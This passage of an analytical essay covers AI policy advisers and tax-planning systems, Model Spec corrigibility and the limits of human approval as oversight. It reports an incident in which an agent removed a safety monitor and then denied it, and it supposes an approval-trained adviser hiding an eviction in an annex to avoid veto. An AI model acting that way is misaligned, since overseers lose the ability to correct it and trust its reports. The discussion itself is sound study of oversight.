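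日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the old and new versions of the Model Spec, describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Ordering it at once and flatly refusing both count as violations. The recommended response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

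On oversight, the Spec departs from the logic of the off-switch game. It tells models to cooperate when authorized people want to monitor, correct or stop them, because a model's judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. A model that is 99 percent confident should therefore defer just as readily. By the adviser's own estimate in the earlier table, this lowers the expected value from 9.85 to 8.9, so a system that only maximized its estimate of welfare wouldn't defer. The loss seems worth accepting as insurance against misplaced confidence. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach and shows that a small set of mathematical objectives is enough to guarantee that a machine accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game.

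A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. A week before updating the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

For a policy adviser, it also matters whose instructions count as evidence. If a minister tells the system to plan the mine, the instruction is clear evidence of what the minister values but almost no evidence about Ana, who gives the system no instructions. Under the Spec, models should consider everyone their work affects, and they need explicit permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow. But it is the user who can give that permission, and here the user is the minister.

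OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. This limits the damage a model could do if it is wrong about what is good for people. It also means that a model following the Spec is not meant to maximize Ana's and Ben's welfare, and that the weight it gives to Ana's home will depend largely on the official using it.

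## AI systems that recommend policy

Researchers have been training AI systems to design policies since at least 2020. Most of these systems set taxes, partly because researchers could compare them with economists' existing formulas for good taxes. For each system, the researchers had to write an objective that a computer could calculate after every trial.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. At the start of each simulated year, a planner sets income tax rates, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learn by trial and error to raise their own utility, and the planner learns the same way to raise its score.

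The researchers tried two scores. One was the agents' average utility, weighted by the inverse of each agent's pre-tax income, and the other was equality multiplied by productivity. They compared the planner's taxes with no taxes, a simplified US federal income tax, and a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner scored highest in every comparison. With four agents, it beat the Saez formula by 8 percent on weighted utility and 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, its leads were 2 and 8.6 percent. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), had reported a 16 percent lead on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, that planner raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent.

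In a much simpler economy, where the Saez formula is optimal, the planner set almost the same taxes as the formula, which suggests that the method works. The planner also kept its lead in the larger simulation when high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. But in the four-agent economy, it charged the highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates just above and below them, and Zheng and colleagues write that they can't explain such schedules intuitively. They don't consider the results ready for real policy, and they warn that somebody could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and use its results to hide this.

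The choice of score even affected which conventional tax looked better. The Saez formula always beat the US tax on weighted utility, but the US tax often won on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's lead also depends on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out, such as moving abroad.

### What equality times productivity rewards

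Multiplying equality by productivity sounds like a neutral compromise, but it contains a definite view of whose money matters. Equality here is 1 minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality, rescaled so that it reaches 1 when one person has everything. Let productivity be the average amount of money per person, and let *xᵢ* be the amount held by the *i*-th poorest of *N* people. The product then simplifies to

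score = sum over *i* of [2(*N* − *i*) / (*N*(*N* − 1))] · *xᵢ*.

For the richest person, *i* equals *N*, so the weight is zero. With four people, the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The planner gains from the richest person's income only if some of it reaches somebody poorer.

With two people, the score is the poorer one's income, so the product gives Ben's income no weight, even if a designer chose it to give his income some. On recorded incomes, the clinic, the road and the mine tie at 10,000 dollars, because better health and eviction aren't income and Ben's extra earnings don't count. Using the dollar equivalents for Ana instead gives 10,600 for the clinic, 10,000 for the road and 7,000 for the mine, which is the same ranking as maximin's.

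### Planners trained on votes and earnings

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind let people vote on the policies in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round of a game, one player received 10 coins and three others received between 2 and 10. The players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players' contributions and votes, then trained a planner to design a rule that would win these networks' votes. New players played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money.

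| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Vote share for the planner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | Case by case | 63.3% |

The planner's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. In the most unequal groups, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule.

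A planner trained on votes has an incentive to favour the majority. When the researchers trained one with simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, it paid mainly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost money, and 57 percent of human players preferred the original planner's rule. The rich player was protected because the majority needed their coins. In a town with Ana and two people like Ben, the mine would win by two votes to one, and Ana can't withhold anything the majority needs. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest changing the objective to protect minorities. A floor under each person's welfare could do this.

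*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) replaced votes with the total money players took home. Four players repeatedly received money from a shared pool and chose how much to return, and the returned money grew. Equal payments usually emptied the pool, because players could keep their share and rely on the others. When payments were proportional to what each player had previously returned, 60 percent of games lasted to the final round, but never with all four players still receiving money.

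The planner's rule produced about 150 percent more money than proportional payments did, and divided it more evenly. It often cut off players who kept too much, but soon let them back in. The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The simpler rule performed about as well and was more popular with players, although the planner had been scored only on earnings, not on whether people liked its rule. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also turns a trained planner's behaviour into readable rules, in simulated networks of overlapping pools.

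### Language models as planners and taxpayers

More recent systems use language models to play both the government and the public. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 simulated workers invented biographies and earning skills that matched US census data. The workers chose their hours, and a language model acting as planner proposed tax rates. By the planner's measure of welfare, its taxes scored 93 percent higher than the actual 2024 federal rates.

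In the paper's experiments, Saez's approach did better than the planner, although the abstract says the planner improved on it. The researchers found a Saez-style schedule by adjusting the planner's proposal, and it scored 114 percent higher than the federal rates. The Saez formula also did better in a second test. The percentages also depend on the researchers' choices. Workers lost utility when a language model judged them dissatisfied with their taxes, and the researchers set this penalty so that rates one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility.

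Karten and colleagues divide each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income so that the poor count more. Taken literally, this gives the planner a reason to keep people poor. Suppose utility grows with the square root of income, nobody pays tax, and Ana's income rises from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars without any extra work. Her utility roughly triples, but the weight on her utility falls to a tenth of what it was, so her contribution to the score drops by about two-thirds.

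Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, returned to equality times productivity as the objective, with a language model playing 50 households over 120 simulated months. Their planner did not clearly outperform the Saez formula or the US tax in the first 40 months, but it outperformed both afterwards. They say their method doesn't rely on contentious welfare calculations, though multiplying equality by productivity is itself such a calculation. Their economy was least productive without taxes, whereas the one in *The AI Economist* was always most productive without them, so the two simulations give opposite answers about whether taxes discourage production.

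Simulated people may also behave unlike real ones. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) gave money to 20 of the 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepali town. After thirteen simulated days, the recipients had spent only 3 to 4 percent of it. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall, though usually over a longer period. Using a different language model changed every outcome the researchers measured. A planner trained in this simulated town would probably learn that cash grants do almost nothing for local shops.

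Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, instead fitted their simulated households to American spending surveys. A language model proposed policies, tested them in the simulation and picked one. The table compares the results in the final simulated year with those of the same language model deciding without the simulation:

| Target | What the model chose | Effect on the target | Effect on GDP |
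|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Lower income taxes | +8.9% | +8.9% |
| Social welfare | Higher and more progressive income taxes | +34.4% | −11.1% |
| Pension fund | Average contribution rate of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | +87.1% | −2.5% |

The model cut taxes when its target was GDP and raised them when its target was welfare, with the same simulated households in both cases. Better forecasts wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from the targets.

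The tax results depend heavily on how people change their working hours, which the simulation predicts poorly. Its errors were only about 6 percent smaller than they would have been if it had predicted the average change for everyone.

### Welfare that the designers wrote

In the main simulation of *The AI Economist*, every agent has the utility function

*u* = (*C*^(1 − *η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) − *L*,

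where *C* is the agent's money, *L* is its total labour, and *η* sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Because the researchers wrote this formula and gave it to every agent, they know each agent's utility exactly and can compare any two. Robbins's objection doesn't apply, because the agents have no welfare beyond the number the researchers assigned. The experiment can therefore show that a planner is good at maximizing a welfare function, but it can't show that the function describes anybody's welfare. An agent earns money by building a house but gets no utility from living in it, so the planner would count an eviction as no loss at all.

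Percentage changes in utility depend on where the scale's zero is set. If a policy raises total utility from 10 to 13.4, that is a 34 percent rise. A scale that adds 100 to each total fits everyone's choices equally well, but on that scale the same policy raises utility by only about 3 percent. A lead of 93 percent on a utility scale therefore doesn't show that people are nearly twice as well off.

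Economists made similar assumptions long before AI planners existed. Manski explains that economists who study optimal taxes usually assume everyone has the same preferences for money and leisure, although people might respond to a higher tax by working less, working more or not changing their hours. Economists then use these assumed preferences both to predict how people will behave and to define what is good for them. In 2014 Manski concluded that economists didn't know enough about people's preferences to evaluate income taxes credibly. Researchers who want more equality also choose how strongly their formula should favour it, without asking the population. An AI planner that uses such a formula applies these choices, which are hidden from a reader who sees only its recommended tax rates.

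Measuring welfare by votes and real earnings avoids having to invent a utility function, but both measures have limits. A vote doesn't show how much a player had at stake. Adding up earnings treats the same amount of money as equally valuable to everyone. This matters little in the voting game, where players could earn at most £8, but a great deal for a national income tax.

### What governments use AI for

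British officials use AI for much narrower work. In interviews with Policy Atlas and Kanders, several participants said departments tend to start from a short list of familiar domestic ideas. They wanted a tool that finds what other countries have tried, how well it worked and whether it could work in Britain. Former advisers to the prime minister also wanted to check quickly whether an idea was plausible before asking a department to study it. These tasks involve finding and organizing evidence, and none requires the tool to maximize a measure of welfare. Two other uses identified in the interviews are closer to judgement: challenging departments' proposals and testing whether planned spending will achieve the promised results. This evidence comes from the people who make the tool, so it may overstate the demand.

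Health care may be where British policy comes closest to optimizing an explicit measure of welfare, and this doesn't depend on AI. Manski describes how the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence estimates the value of treatments from people's answers to questions about hypothetical states of health. The institute uses these estimates to recommend which treatments the National Health Service should pay for.

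### Whether advising is safer than deciding

Officials who can refuse a recommendation are a real safeguard. They may know, for example, that the proposed site for a clinic floods every spring, and voters can hold their minister responsible for the decision. Koster and colleagues rely on this division of labour when they present their planner as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to implement.

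But officials can refuse only what they see, so if the adviser never mentions the clinic, nobody gets a chance to object to its absence. Officials also make mistakes. Suppose an official wrongly approves 5 percent of harmful plans, and the system submits another harmful plan after each refusal. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that one gets through exceeds 50 percent by the fourteenth submission.

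Much depends on how carefully officials check an AI system's advice. Gilbert has more than once watched four men in Downing Street invent a policy overnight to announce in the morning. She also describes a 2022 order that told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", partly because the term supposedly damaged public confidence, though she could find no poll on the question. An AI adviser might help by producing the relevant research within minutes. But people in such a hurry are unlikely to notice what it left out, and some officials interviewed about Policy Atlas wanted material they could put straight into a briefing.

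Advice is therefore safer than automatic decisions when officials have time and other sources of information, and can add their own options. Without these, requiring an official's approval may affect who is responsible for the mine more than how likely it is to be built.

### Approval as a target

Developers often train language models on whether people approve of their answers. If they trained a policy adviser on whether officials accepted its recommendations, approval would become its target. Suppose the adviser can write four briefs, with these chances of acceptance:

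| Brief | Chance that the official accepts |
|---|---|
| The clinic, with its running costs | 50% |
| The clinic, without its running costs | 70% |
| The mine, with Ana's eviction on the first page | 20% |
| The mine, with Ana's eviction in an annex | 80% |

If a proposed mine involves an eviction, a system trained to maximize how often officials accept its recommendations will recommend the mine and put the eviction in an annex. Every sentence in the brief may be true. The official can still veto the proposal, but the system has learned to present it in the way least likely to be vetoed.

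The success of DeepMind's vote-trained planner doesn't show that this kind of training is safe. Players voted after living under each rule for ten rounds, with money at stake. The planner could win their votes only by changing what they received, because it couldn't write anything to persuade them. An official, by contrast, usually approves a policy before it has had any effect, based on the adviser's description of it. Developers could wait and score the advice on its results, but they would then need to decide which results count as success.

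Approval can still be a useful test. A government would have good reason to prefer a rule that people understand and like, such as DeepMind's simpler sharing rule, even if it scored slightly lower.

### Four forms of advice

How much an official can check also depends on the form of the advice. On the logarithmic income curve, where *k* is how much more welfare Ben gets than Ana from the same proportional raise, an adviser could report any of the following:

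| Form of advice | What the official reads | What the adviser has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One best policy | Build the clinic | A value of *k*, which the official never sees |
| A ranking under stated weights | The clinic is best if *k* is 1, the road if it is 3, and the mine if it is 5 | Which values to show |
| Every option that isn't worse for everyone than another | The clinic, the road and the mine all remain | Which options to compare |
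| Only conclusions that hold across a range | The mine is worst for every *k* from 1 to 4 | The range |

A single recommendation is quick to read, but an official who disagrees with it can't tell whether they dispute the forecast or the weight given to Ana's losses. Stating the weights makes the source of the disagreement clear. Manski gives an example from climate policy, where economists must decide how much to discount harm to future generations. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a low discount rate and recommended fast cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a high one and recommended slow cuts. Readers who knew both rates could see that much of the disagreement was about how much the future should count.

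Listing every option except those the Pareto principle rules out requires no view about *k*. The principle rules out an option only if another would help someone without hurting anyone else. The only such option here is doing nothing, because either the clinic or the road would help one person without hurting the other. Manski quotes earlier economists who criticized this approach because it answered so few of the questions governments face.

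An adviser that reports only the conclusions that hold across a range of *k* is applying Sen's partial comparability, which often leaves several options unranked. If it must still name one, it could minimize the maximum regret. An option's regret at a given *k* is how far its score falls below the best score available at that *k*, and the adviser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Manski and two co-authors used this method to find a climate policy that accounts for economists' different discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent a year.

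For *k* between 1 and 6, the largest regrets for Ana and Ben are:

| | Clinic | Road | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Ana's unit of welfare | 0.157 | **0.096** | 0.320 |
| In Ben's unit of welfare | **0.026** | 0.039 | 0.320 |

The method picks the road in Ana's unit and the clinic in Ben's, so it has the same unit problem as averaging over *k*. Its choice also depends on the range, because it picks the clinic in Ana's unit too if the range stops at 4 instead of 6. Manski also points out that the method ignores how many people hold each view, so one adviser with an extreme opinion about *k* could change the recommendation by widening the range.

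A ranking under several stated weights seems the most useful of these forms for a choice like this one, provided that officials can change the weights and add options themselves. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that supports part of this. Policymakers can intervene in a simulation while it runs, look at why individual simulated people acted as they did, and compare how events unfold under different choices. This gives them more control over which possibilities they see. But language models generate the simulated people's behavior, so officials would also need to know whether those people spend, work and move house as their own citizens do.
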